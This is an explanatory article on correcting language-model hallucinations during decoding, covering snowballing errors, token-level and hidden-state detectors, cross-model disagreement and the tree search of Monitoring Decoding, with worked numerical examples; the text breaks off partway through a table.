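# Correcting language-model hallucinations during decoding with tree search and a verifier

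## What does it mean to correct a hallucination while the text is being written?

A large language model is a program that continues a text in small pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Some of what it writes is fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination. They try to reduce it when they train the model, after the model has finished writing, or while it is writing, which is called correction during decoding. In this last approach, a program checks the text in progress, marks the places that look unreliable, tries other wordings there as the branches of a small tree, and keeps the branch that a scoring function, the verifier, rates best. The model being corrected is called the base model, and its weights do not change.

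### From probabilities to text

At every step, the base model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Sydney" 0.5, "Canberra" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.1 (these numbers are invented). Decoding is the process of picking a token, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, distinguishes decoding from training and from the wording of prompts.

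Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it writes "Sydney" every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "Canberra" in four runs out of ten. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Raising it from 1 to 2 changes the three probabilities to roughly 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least likely tokens before drawing. None of these methods changes a token after it is written.

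Beam search keeps several partial texts and ranks them by the product of their token probabilities. Suppose a model naming Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. The most likely next token is a comma after "Sydney", at 0.4, and a full stop after "Canberra", at 0.9. The two-token continuations then have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so a beam of width two, which keeps both openings, now prefers "Canberra". Greedy decoding would have kept only "Sydney". But the beam search calculation includes no check of which city is the capital. If the 0.4 and 0.9 were swapped, beam search would prefer "Sydney", at 0.45 against 0.16. Beam search ranks texts by likelihood, and a verifier is an attempt to rank them by reliability instead.

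### Two kinds of error

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which are false statements about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a text or image that the user supplied. These names are still in use. An output can contain one type of error without the other. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, the source passage states that water has a smell, so a summary stating that water is odorless is true but unfaithful.

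A verifier can check faithfulness by comparing the text with its source, but to check factuality it needs facts from somewhere, and the base model may not contain them. Cleaner training data would not remove that need, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even from an error-free corpus.

### Snowballing

The main reason to correct a hallucination before the answer is complete is that a false token changes what comes after it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions. Some asked whether a number is prime, some whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and some whether a list of flights connects two cities. The researchers chose questions they expected no such model could work out within a single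 token. Yet GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98%, and when that opening was wrong, they went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677, which is prime, is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745 (which is 9685). In a separate session, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong overall. When the models were shown their own false justifications in isolation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

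Changing the temperature made little difference. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced GPT-4's error rate to about 4%, although 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. Zhang and colleagues thought beam search might help, because it could keep an opening that did not yet commit to an answer, but they could not test it because OpenAI's interface did not offer it. The models date from 2023 and the questions were designed to provoke the failure, so the rates do not carry over to current systems.

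On their account, the model had the right information, but its early commitment kept that information out of the answer. This does not seem to be true in every case. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure questions in which a wrong fact led to further claims. Of these, 72 came from ALLaM-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest from Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact worked just as well. With it, 61% of continuations were free of error, against 55% with the correct fact, a difference well within chance. When asked the questions again from scratch, the models got 2 of the 111 right.

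For obscure facts, the base model had hardly any correct information that ordinary decoding was suppressing. A search that only reorders the model's own preferences can find little in such cases, so the missing information has to come from outside the model. Even after a correct repair, 48.1% of the answers contained another error further on, so a system has to keep checking after it fixes a token.

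Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing claim by claim in long answers from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. An obscure topic would also produce runs of errors, without any snowballing, but the effect persisted in answers that mixed true and false claims. The larger models made fewer false claims overall, but their ratio was higher because the error rate fell faster with size after true claims than after false ones. A Claude model with web search labelled the claims, and no human spot-checked the labels.

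Chakrabarti also found that the base model's uncertainty jumps at the first false claim and then halves within a single token, while its disagreement with a stronger model lasts several tokens longer. A verifier that reads only the base model's uncertainty is therefore most likely to catch an error at its very start. Chakrabarti then tested a correction method that uses a stronger model to score the candidates at each step. Where the two models diverged past a threshold, the method lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was far from its average. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% across six models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.2 families. Chakrabarti notes that this result is an upper bound, because the method needs the stronger model running alongside.

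Reasoning models may be less prone to snowballing errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in models of more than 200 billion parameters, but Qwen3 models with thinking switched on held steady. Results were mixed in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that measures how many wrong references from the first turn reappear later. With thinking, the share repeated fell from 20% to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 5% to 9% for GPT-5. Both experiments tested errors carried from one turn to another, and snowballing within a single answer could behave differently.

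### Before, during or after

Training a model to hallucinate less changes its weights once and adds no time to each answer. The other alternative to correction during writing is to check the finished answer. A system can generate several complete answers and keep the best, or it can find the false spans in one answer and rewrite only those, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) classifies as post-repair. Checking at this stage can use the whole answer, which isn't available while the text is still being written.

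Correcting a finished text works less well because errors snowball. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that the sentences after a false one build on it, so repairing only that sentence later leaves them uncorrected. If the repair comes at once, the model continues from the corrected text. The cleanest comparison of early and late checking is in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), which studies pipelines where one model agent hands its text to the next. Hallucination survival was 42.2 percentage points lower when the same checking tools ran at every hand-off than when they ran once at the end. This supports correction during writing only by analogy, because agents rewriting one another's work differ from a model generating tokens in a sentence.

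### The loop

The methods share one procedure. The base model writes a segment, which may be a token, a phrase or a sentence, and the verifier scores it. If the score is high enough, the program keeps the segment and the model continues writing. If the score is too low, the program deletes the segment and gathers a candidate set of alternatives. Deletion is called rollback when it extends into earlier text. Each candidate starts a branch. The verifier scores the branches, the program prunes all but the best few, and the base model extends those that remain. When a branch is good enough, or the search has reached its depth limit, the program adds the best branch to the answer and repeats the procedure from there. In the Australian example, the verifier would flag "Sydney", and with access to an atlas it would choose "Canberra" from the candidates even though the base model had ranked it lower.

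Pruning reduces the computation this search needs. With four candidates per branch at each of five levels, a full tree has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 nodes to score. If the program keeps only two branches per level, it scores four nodes at the first level and eight at each of the others, 36 in all. But pruning may discard a branch that starts poorly and would have ended well.

Correction during decoding depends on the verifier, and factual prose such as a biography has no equivalent of the unit tests that check a program. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of search methods for language models, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge tree search most effective for tasks with a reliable final check, such as unit tests or a numeric answer in mathematics. For knowledge tasks, where verification is only partial, they describe the scoring signal as "fragile if noisy".

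Within the loop, methods differ mainly in three design choices. The first is what information the verifier uses. It may use only the base model's own probabilities, or it may consult a second model, a classifier trained on labelled errors, or documents from a search engine. The second is how much text it checks at a time. Wei and colleagues note that smaller units allow more flexible guidance but multiply the branches and the computation. A single token is also often too little to judge, since "19" at the start of a date is neither true nor false. The third is how far ahead the search looks. A method can score only the words already on the branch, or it can first generate a possible continuation and include that in the score.

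### From single repairs to trees

In an early version of the loop, from July 2023 and without a tree, Varshney and colleagues had GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) write an article one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they instructed the model to list the key concepts in it, such as a name, a date or a place, and scored each concept by the probability of its least likely token. They used the minimum rather than the average because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in one token. If a model is unsure who the US president is, it will give "Joe" a low probability and then "Biden" a probability near 1, so an average would hide the uncertainty. For each low-scoring concept, the model wrote a yes/no question, a web search fetched evidence, and the model answered the question from that evidence. If the answer contradicted the sentence, the model rewrote the sentence and continued from the new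 version. In their example, a draft gave the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler's birthplace as Jupiter, Florida, and the repair changed it to Austin, Texas.

The authors checked the first five sentences on each of 150 topics by hand and found that the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. In a test of only 50 sentences from Vicuna-13B, an open model, it fell from 56% to 18%. The verifier caught 88% of false concepts when it used web search and 46% when the model answered from memory. About four in ten of the concepts flagged using web search were correct, but rewriting made only 3% of the wrongly flagged sentences false.

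Their figures give a rough idea of how much the timing contributed. The web check caught 86% of false sentences, and rewriting fixed 57.6% of those. If correcting one sentence had no effect on later ones, these rates would have lowered the share of false sentences from 47.5% to roughly 25%. The observed share was much lower, at 14.5%, as one would expect if corrected sentences led to better ones after them. The retrieved evidence may also have helped the later sentences, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

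*Ever*, which followed in November 2023, similarly checks and corrects the text after every sentence, also to keep errors from snowballing. Both methods repair a single continuation and keep no alternatives, so a bad repair remains unless a later check catches it. The tree-search methods that appeared between 2023 and 2026, including KCTS, HaluSearch, Monitoring Decoding and SHARS, keep several continuations and use the verifier to choose among them.

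## How can a system tell which tokens are unreliable?

A detector is a verifier that flags unreliable text. The higher its score, the more likely the text is to be false. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Speed also matters, because a detector inside the decoding loop runs repeatedly while the user waits.

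### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest signals are numbers the base model computes anyway. The simplest is the probability of the token it has just written. Over a passage of T tokens, these probabilities combine into perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(w_t)), which is high when the model rated its own tokens as unlikely. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H_t = −Σ_i p_t(i) log p_t(i)

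Here p_t(i) is the probability of vocabulary token i at step t. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.94 (with natural logarithms). If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.11. Swapping the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" doesn't change the entropy, so entropy can show where the model was uncertain but not which token is right.

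Entropy works fairly well on short answers but less well on long ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested several signals for detecting false entities, such as names, dates and citations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROC fell to 0.74 and 0.71 on LongFact, whose prompts ask for long and detailed answers, and to 0.67 and 0.65 on medical questions.

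Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, got an even worse result. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 200 LongFact prompts, split the answers into single claims and checked each claim with Google Search. They then tried to separate 223 false claims from 223 true ones by token probability and by entropy, averaging each measure over all the tokens, over the one, three or five least certain, and over the least certain 5, 10 or 15%. No version was reliably better than chance. They repeated the test on entity tokens alone, in case words like "the" had hidden the signal, and got much the same result.

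Their explanation is that these numbers measure confidence in a particular string of words. A sentence about a bridge can begin "Completed in 1932", "It opened in 1932" or "The bridge dates from 1932", and the model spreads its probability over all of them even if it is sure of the year. A long answer contains hundreds of such harmless choices. High probability is also an unreliable sign of truth, since a model that has learned a false claim well will write it with high probability.

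The two experiments disagree about how weak a signal probability and entropy give on long text, with results somewhere between useless and mediocre. Obeso and colleagues scored each entity by its most suspicious token, while Qin and colleagues scored whole claims and had only 446 of them, from one model. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that an answer's lowest token probability stays much the same whether or not the answer is hallucinated, which counts against scoring a concept by its least likely token, as Varshney and colleagues did in 2023. Entropy was more informative in that study, though in Arabic it may also reflect the language's variety of word forms.

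### Why log-probability misses confident errors

A monitor could instead add up the evidence over many tokens and raise an alarm when the total drifts too far. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, prove that token log-probability is the wrong quantity to add up. Suppose the monitor compares each token's log-probability with the value it should expect. When the model samples a token from its own distribution, that expected value is Σ p log p, which is −H_t. The deviation is therefore

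D_t = log p(w_t) + H_t

and its average is zero at every step, whether the text is true or false. The running total shows only that the model is sampling as it should. If the model falls into a loop and repeats a phrase with probability near 1, both terms are close to zero and the monitor stays silent. On artificial token streams, such a monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy ones and on only 42% of the confident loops.

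The proof assumes that the same model generates and scores the samples. If the scores are instead compared with those of a second model with distribution q, the average of log p − log q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero only where they agree. Monitoring Decoding uses this kind of comparison in its probability-ratio monitor.

Ettifouri and colleagues replace log-probability with an alarm score a_t between 0 and 1, weighted 0.7 on word-for-word repetition and 0.3 on sudden rises in entropy. Their monitor, e-CUSUM, accumulates it as

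S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + log(1 + λ(a_n − μ0)))

where μ0 is the level expected in healthy text and λ sets how strongly each score counts. The total grows only if the score stays above μ0. Without the floor at zero there would be a guarantee against false alarms: if the expected score never exceeded μ0 in healthy text, the product of the factors 1 + λ(a_n − μ0) would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The floor lets the monitor react quickly after a long healthy stretch but breaks the guarantee, so they measured the false-alarm rate directly.

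The monitor's performance depended heavily on the setting μ0. At 0.15, it fired on about 94% of answers. At 0.41, a value taken from healthy examples, about 60% of its alarms were on failing answers, while 38% of all answers failed. When the program responded to alarms by backing up and trying again, a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems rose from 63% to 69%. That gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the retries increased token use by 28%. The monitor also looks for degenerating text, so it can miss a false date that the model writes once with high confidence, which produces neither repetition nor a jump in entropy.

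### Branching where entropy is high

A more modest use of entropy is to choose where a search should try alternatives. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that about 80% of the tokens in a model's reasoning have low entropy, while the rest include the points where a solution could go in different directions. Its program samples normally while H_t is below a threshold, set at the 80th percentile. Above the threshold, it applies a second test to screen out words such as "the" and "it", where the model is only undecided about grammar. It takes the most likely next token and finds the largest attention weight linking that token to any earlier one. If this weight is also high, the program opens a branch for each of the few most likely tokens. It stops branching once the tree has 20 leaves, then continues each one to a finished answer.

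They compared the 20 leaves with 20 independent samples from Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of the 20 answers was right. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the tree raised the 7B model's success rate from 80.6% to 83.4% but lowered the 14B model's from 88.4% to 85.6%. Most other comparisons favoured the tree slightly. Branching at random places did clearly worse, so using entropy to choose where to branch helped.

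The benchmarks all covered mathematics and science reasoning, and none tested factual recall. In those subjects, a solver can often reach the same answer by two methods, and branching makes sense where the model gives them similar probabilities. But if a model assigns high probability to a wrong birthplace, entropy stays low and the tree never branches there. The evaluation also counts any correct leaf as a success, so it does not test whether a program could pick out that leaf.

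### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem by comparing meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the calculation in three steps. The program samples several answers to the same question, typically ten. It then groups them with a language-inference model, putting two answers in one cluster if each implies the other. Finally it computes entropy over the clusters:

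p(C | x) = Σ_(s in C) p(s | x)

H_SE(x) = −Σ_C p(C | x) log p(C | x)

Here x is the question, s is an answer and C is a cluster of answers with the same meaning. In practice, the share of samples in a cluster can serve as an estimate of its probability. Suppose four of ten samples read "Canberra", three "It's Canberra" and three "Canberra is the capital". Treated as three distinct strings, these answers have an entropy of 1.09, but they form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is 0. If six samples named Canberra and four named Sydney, the semantic entropy would be 0.67.

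Sampling makes this take 5 to 10 times as much computation as writing one answer, and a program that checks during decoding would have to repeat the sampling at every segment it tests. Semantic entropy also can't detect a wrong answer that every sample repeats, since it is 0 whether all ten samples are "Sydney" or all ten are "Canberra".

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats when resampled. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 further samples had the same meaning. On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors,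 but the number of self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. As models improve, resampling therefore misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

### Classifiers on hidden states

Before a model turns its calculations into token probabilities, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads this list. In its simplest, linear form it computes

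p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where h_i is the hidden state of token i, σ squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and b. The base model has already produced h_i, so the added work is tiny. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, against 4.3 seconds to generate the answer.

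Kossen and colleagues trained their 2024 probes to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low, so the probes need neither repeated sampling in use nor labels of what is true. They worked better on new question sets than probes trained on correctness did, but worse than semantic entropy computed from repeated samples. More recent probes trained on correctness do better when training and test questions come from the same set. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared methods on four question sets and on models of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. In all 12 combinations, a correctness probe on a single token beat the semantic entropy probe, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.93 against 0.73 to 0.87. Their detector uses the strongest evidence from across all the tokens in an answer and still handles several thousand short answers per second.

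These detectors score a complete answer, but Obeso and colleagues built theirs to score tokens as the model generates them. They collected long answers from five open models and had Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, mark each entity as supported or not. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden states near the top of the model, and a stronger version that also adds LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices) to the layers below. The table gives their results on LongFact. Recall is the share of false entities caught at the threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

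| Signal | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall, 8B | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes also did well on mathematics problems they had not trained on, which suggests that they detect more than invented names. Adapters change what the base model writes, but penalizing that change during training kept the output almost the same, and the AUROC for the 8B model stayed at 0.89.

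There are reasons for caution about these numbers. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure missed about 19% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. The evaluation scores only spans that the labeller had picked out, so the 10% false-alarm rate excludes false alarms on the words in between. The probes also target single entities, whereas many false statements pair a real person with a real prize that someone else won. When Obeso and colleagues used the probe to make Llama-3.3-70B decline doubtful questions, the model lost about half of its correct answers in exchange for a worthwhile reduction in hallucination.

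### Agreement with a second model

A second model can help where the base model is confidently wrong, provided it does not share the mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the base model's answer to a reference model and record the probability q that it gives each token. Cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log q(w_t))

A related measure, cross-model entropy, averages the reference model's entropy at the same positions. Both measures need one pass of the reference model over the finished text, which takes much less compute than having it write its own answer. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that token a low probability.

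On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, against 0.595 for the base model's own entropy. The models ranged from 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and a reference model of the same size from another family did as well as a much stronger one. For factual recall, tested on TriviaQA without a source passage, the base model's entropy did slightly better, at 0.779 against 0.750. With a passage, cross-model perplexity did better the further the reference model's accuracy exceeded the base model's. When the two were almost equally accurate, as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were, its AUROC fell to 0.42. The reference model's perplexity can help flag a false fact only if that model has learned the true one. It may also be high for a correct answer with unusual phrasing, so the wording problem partly remains.

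Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore trained one probe on the base model's hidden states and another on those of a second model reading the same answer, and took a weighted average of the probes' outputs. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved detection slightly.

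The second model can also be a trained detector. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of mathematical solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. On MATH-500, the smallest detector had an F1 score of 63.6, compared with 55.1 for QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found. Increasing the detector's size mainly reduced false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter detector's F1 was only slightly higher, at 64.6, but it flagged 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 5.2% for the smallest.

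### The signals on a common benchmark

Papers use different models, questions and settings, so their scores are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same answers, from 17 datasets and four open models. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for some of these detectors. SelfCheckGPT tests whether other sampled answers contradict the first, and SAPLMA and MIND are classifiers on hidden states.

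| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (inference model) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

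Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT need the most compute of the methods tested, yet semantic entropy did worse than perplexity, which needs almost no extra compute. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question where Kossen and colleagues drew ten, which may account for part of the gap. The best hidden-state classifiers scored highest, but not all of them did well. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averaged 0.75 over all tasks and CCS averaged 0.57. In summarisation, where the errors are failures to stay faithful to the source, no detector reached 0.70 on any of the four models. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single label, so the benchmark does not measure how well a detector finds the wrong words within an answer.

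A good score on complete answers may also depend on cues that are missing while the text is still being written. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that are meant to judge a chain of reasoning. One test, FORCE, replaced the final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. The other, REMOVE, deleted the steps that announce the answer. A detector that judges the reasoning should score about the same after either edit, but across four benchmarks and five models, several existing detectors' scores changed sharply because they relied on the final answer. A simple scorer that counts features such as hedging words and irregular step lengths held up better. The tests used reasoning problems, and a biography has no final answer, but a detector that depends on the ending is of little use while any text is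 still being written.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a program checks 1,000 blocks of text, of which 5% are wrong, and its detector catches 80% of the wrong blocks while flagging 10% of the good ones. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong blocks and 95 of the 950 good ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are right. In general, with a share b of wrong blocks, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct flags is

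rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If 20% of the blocks were wrong, 67% of the same detector's flags would be right. With 5% of blocks wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4% for half the flags to be right. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how common errors are.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained probes to find the token at which a false span begins in answers by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. These onset tokens made up 2.4% of the text. A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.90, yet only 32% of the tokens it flagged were onsets, and it found 39% of all onsets. A heavier classifier raised the share of correct flags to 54% but found just 23% of the onsets. It also reads the tokens after the error, which a program correcting text as it is generated cannot do.

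Using a second model also helped detect errors. With the heavier classifier, the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how rare errors are, was 0.36 using SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.47 using those of Gemma 2 (2B) reading the same text. Guessing would score 0.024. With some classifiers, SmolLM2 was also slightly better than the larger Mistral-7B at finding Mistral's errors, though this comparison used only 57 error onsets.

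Checking blocks instead of single tokens reduces the share of false flags somewhat, because a block is more likely to contain an error. If 1% of tokens begin an error and the errors occur independently, about 5% of five-token blocks contain one. The worked example uses this 5% rate, and seven in ten flags there still fall on correct text. A search that acts on these flags therefore needs to keep the original wording among its candidates.

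## How does tree search replace a flagged token?

In *Monitoring Decoding*, Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) used tree search to replace flagged text in short blocks, and tested the method on factual questions and school mathematics. The base model generates three tokens at a time, and a reference model from the same family, roughly ten times larger, scores each block. If the reference model's probabilities for a block fall too far below the base model's, the program rebuilds the block with a small tree. Neither model needs extra training.

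Chang and colleagues argue that most tokens in an answer are easy and only a few decide whether it is true, so a program can replace just those few instead of resampling whole answers. *R2R* (2025) gives separate support for this and describes a system that hands selected tokens from a small model to a large one. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 7.6 million tokens in answer to 2,094 queries, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model differed from it on only 11% of them. Only some of those differences changed the course of the answer. The large model in that system writes the selected tokens itself, whereas the one in Monitoring Decoding only scores tokens, and every token in the answer comes from the base model's own list of likely continuations.

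### The monitor

Let p be the probability that the base model gives a token and q the probability that the reference model gives the same token after the same text. The ratio q/p is 1 where the models agree. It is 0.05 where the reference model finds the token twenty times less likely than the base model does. For a block of m tokens y_1 … y_m, the monitor adds up the weighted ratios:

r = Σ_(s=1..m) w_s · q(y_s) / p(y_s), with w_s = 1/n_s

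Here n_s is the number of answer tokens that come before y_s. The block passes if

min(1, r) > γ0 · Σ_(s=1..m) w_s

where γ0 is a setting between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues call min(1, r) the probability of accepting the block. They take the expression from speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a large model by having it check tokens that a small one has drafted. Speculative decoding can accept a token at random with such a probability, but Monitoring Decoding makes no random draw and simply compares the number with the threshold. The ratio makes sense only if both models divide text into the same tokens, which is one reason to take them from the same family.

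Suppose the base model has written "Australia is a federation of six states and its capital", counted here as ten tokens, and continues with "is", "Sydney" and a comma. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The weights are 1/10, 1/11 and 1/12. The two models agree on "is", so its ratio is 1.0. The base model gives "Sydney" 0.60 and the reference model gives it 0.03, a ratio of 0.05. The comma has a ratio of 0.9. The score is then

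r = 1.0/10 + 0.05/11 + 0.9/12 ≈ 0.180

The weights sum to 0.274, so the threshold is 0.137 when γ0 is 0.5 and 0.192 when γ0 is 0.7. The block containing Sydney passes at the lower threshold but fails at the higher one.

Dividing both sides of the rule by the sum of the weights shows that, unless the cap at 1 applies, a block passes when the weighted average of its ratios exceeds γ0. In the example, that average is 0.65. If the reference model had given "Sydney" a probability of zero, the average would have been 0.64, and the block would still have passed at a threshold of 0.5. A three-token block with one bad token between two good ones passes unless γ0 is above roughly two thirds. A lower threshold can still work if disagreement spreads over several tokens. Chakrabarti's measurements suggest that it often does, since disagreement with a stronger model lasted several tokens longer than the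 base model's own uncertainty.

The same division also cancels most of the effect of the weights. Chang and colleagues justify the weights by saying that early tokens set the foundation for the rest of the answer and matter more. But the threshold shrinks with the weights, so an early block faces the same test as a late one. The weights only favour earlier tokens within a block, and only slightly. After ten tokens, the three tokens in a block get 36%, 33% and 30% of the weight, and after a hundred their shares are almost equal.

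At the start of an answer, n_1 is zero, so the printed formula leaves the first weight undefined. If the count started at one instead, the first three weights would be 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 1.83. At γ0 = 0.7 the threshold would be 1.28, and since the left side can't exceed 1, the program would rebuild the first block of every answer. This could matter a lot for short trivia answers, because the first few tokens often contain the whole fact.

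### Why the missing logarithm matters

Chang and colleagues adapted their monitor from *TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a tree search for answers that people will like. *TreeBoN*'s score uses the same weights but sums the logarithms of the ratios, and the numerator comes from a model trained on preferences between answers, not from a larger model. There is a theoretical reason to trust this sum for such a model, because without the weights it is proportional to the change in the reward expected at the end of the answer. That argument concerns preference, so it doesn't show that a larger model's ratios track truth. *TreeBoN* also scores much longer pieces of text, 48 to 192 tokens per layer in its standard setting, compared with three in Monitoring Decoding.

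Averaging logarithms instead of raw ratios would have changed the result for Sydney. The logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, which lowers the weighted average to −1.03, equivalent to a typical ratio of 0.36, so Sydney would fail at either setting. With raw ratios, a very low value can reduce the total by no more than its own share, but a very high value can increase it without limit.

Another reason to prefer logarithms is that, if the base model samples its tokens, the expected raw ratio is Σ p · (q/p) = Σ q = 1, however much the two models disagree. The expected logarithm of the ratio falls further below zero the more they differ. This is less of a problem for Monitoring Decoding, which takes the base model's most likely token instead of sampling. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.95, the ratio can't exceed about 1.05, and it will be much lower if the token is an error that the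 reference model rejects.

### Rebuilding the block

When a block fails, the program discards the block's m tokens and grows a tree from the last accepted token. It tries N tokens after each path and keeps K paths.

1. Start with a single path, which holds the prompt and all the text accepted so far.
2. Extend every path with each of the N tokens that the base model rates most likely to come next.
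3. Score the extended paths with the monitor and keep the best K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the paths are m tokens longer.
5. Add the best-scored path to the answer and let the base model write its next block.

Chang and colleagues describe sampling the candidates, but their algorithm takes the top N, so the search gives the same result every time. If K is no larger than N, the search scores N candidates at the first level and K × N at each later one. With m = 3, N = 2 and K = 2, it scores 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 candidates, compared with 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 in a full tree, so pruning saves little in a tree this small.

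The table follows the search for the Sydney block. A path's score is the sum of its weighted ratios.

| Level | Path after "its capital" | Base (newest token) | Reference (newest token) | Ratio | Path score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.100 | kept |
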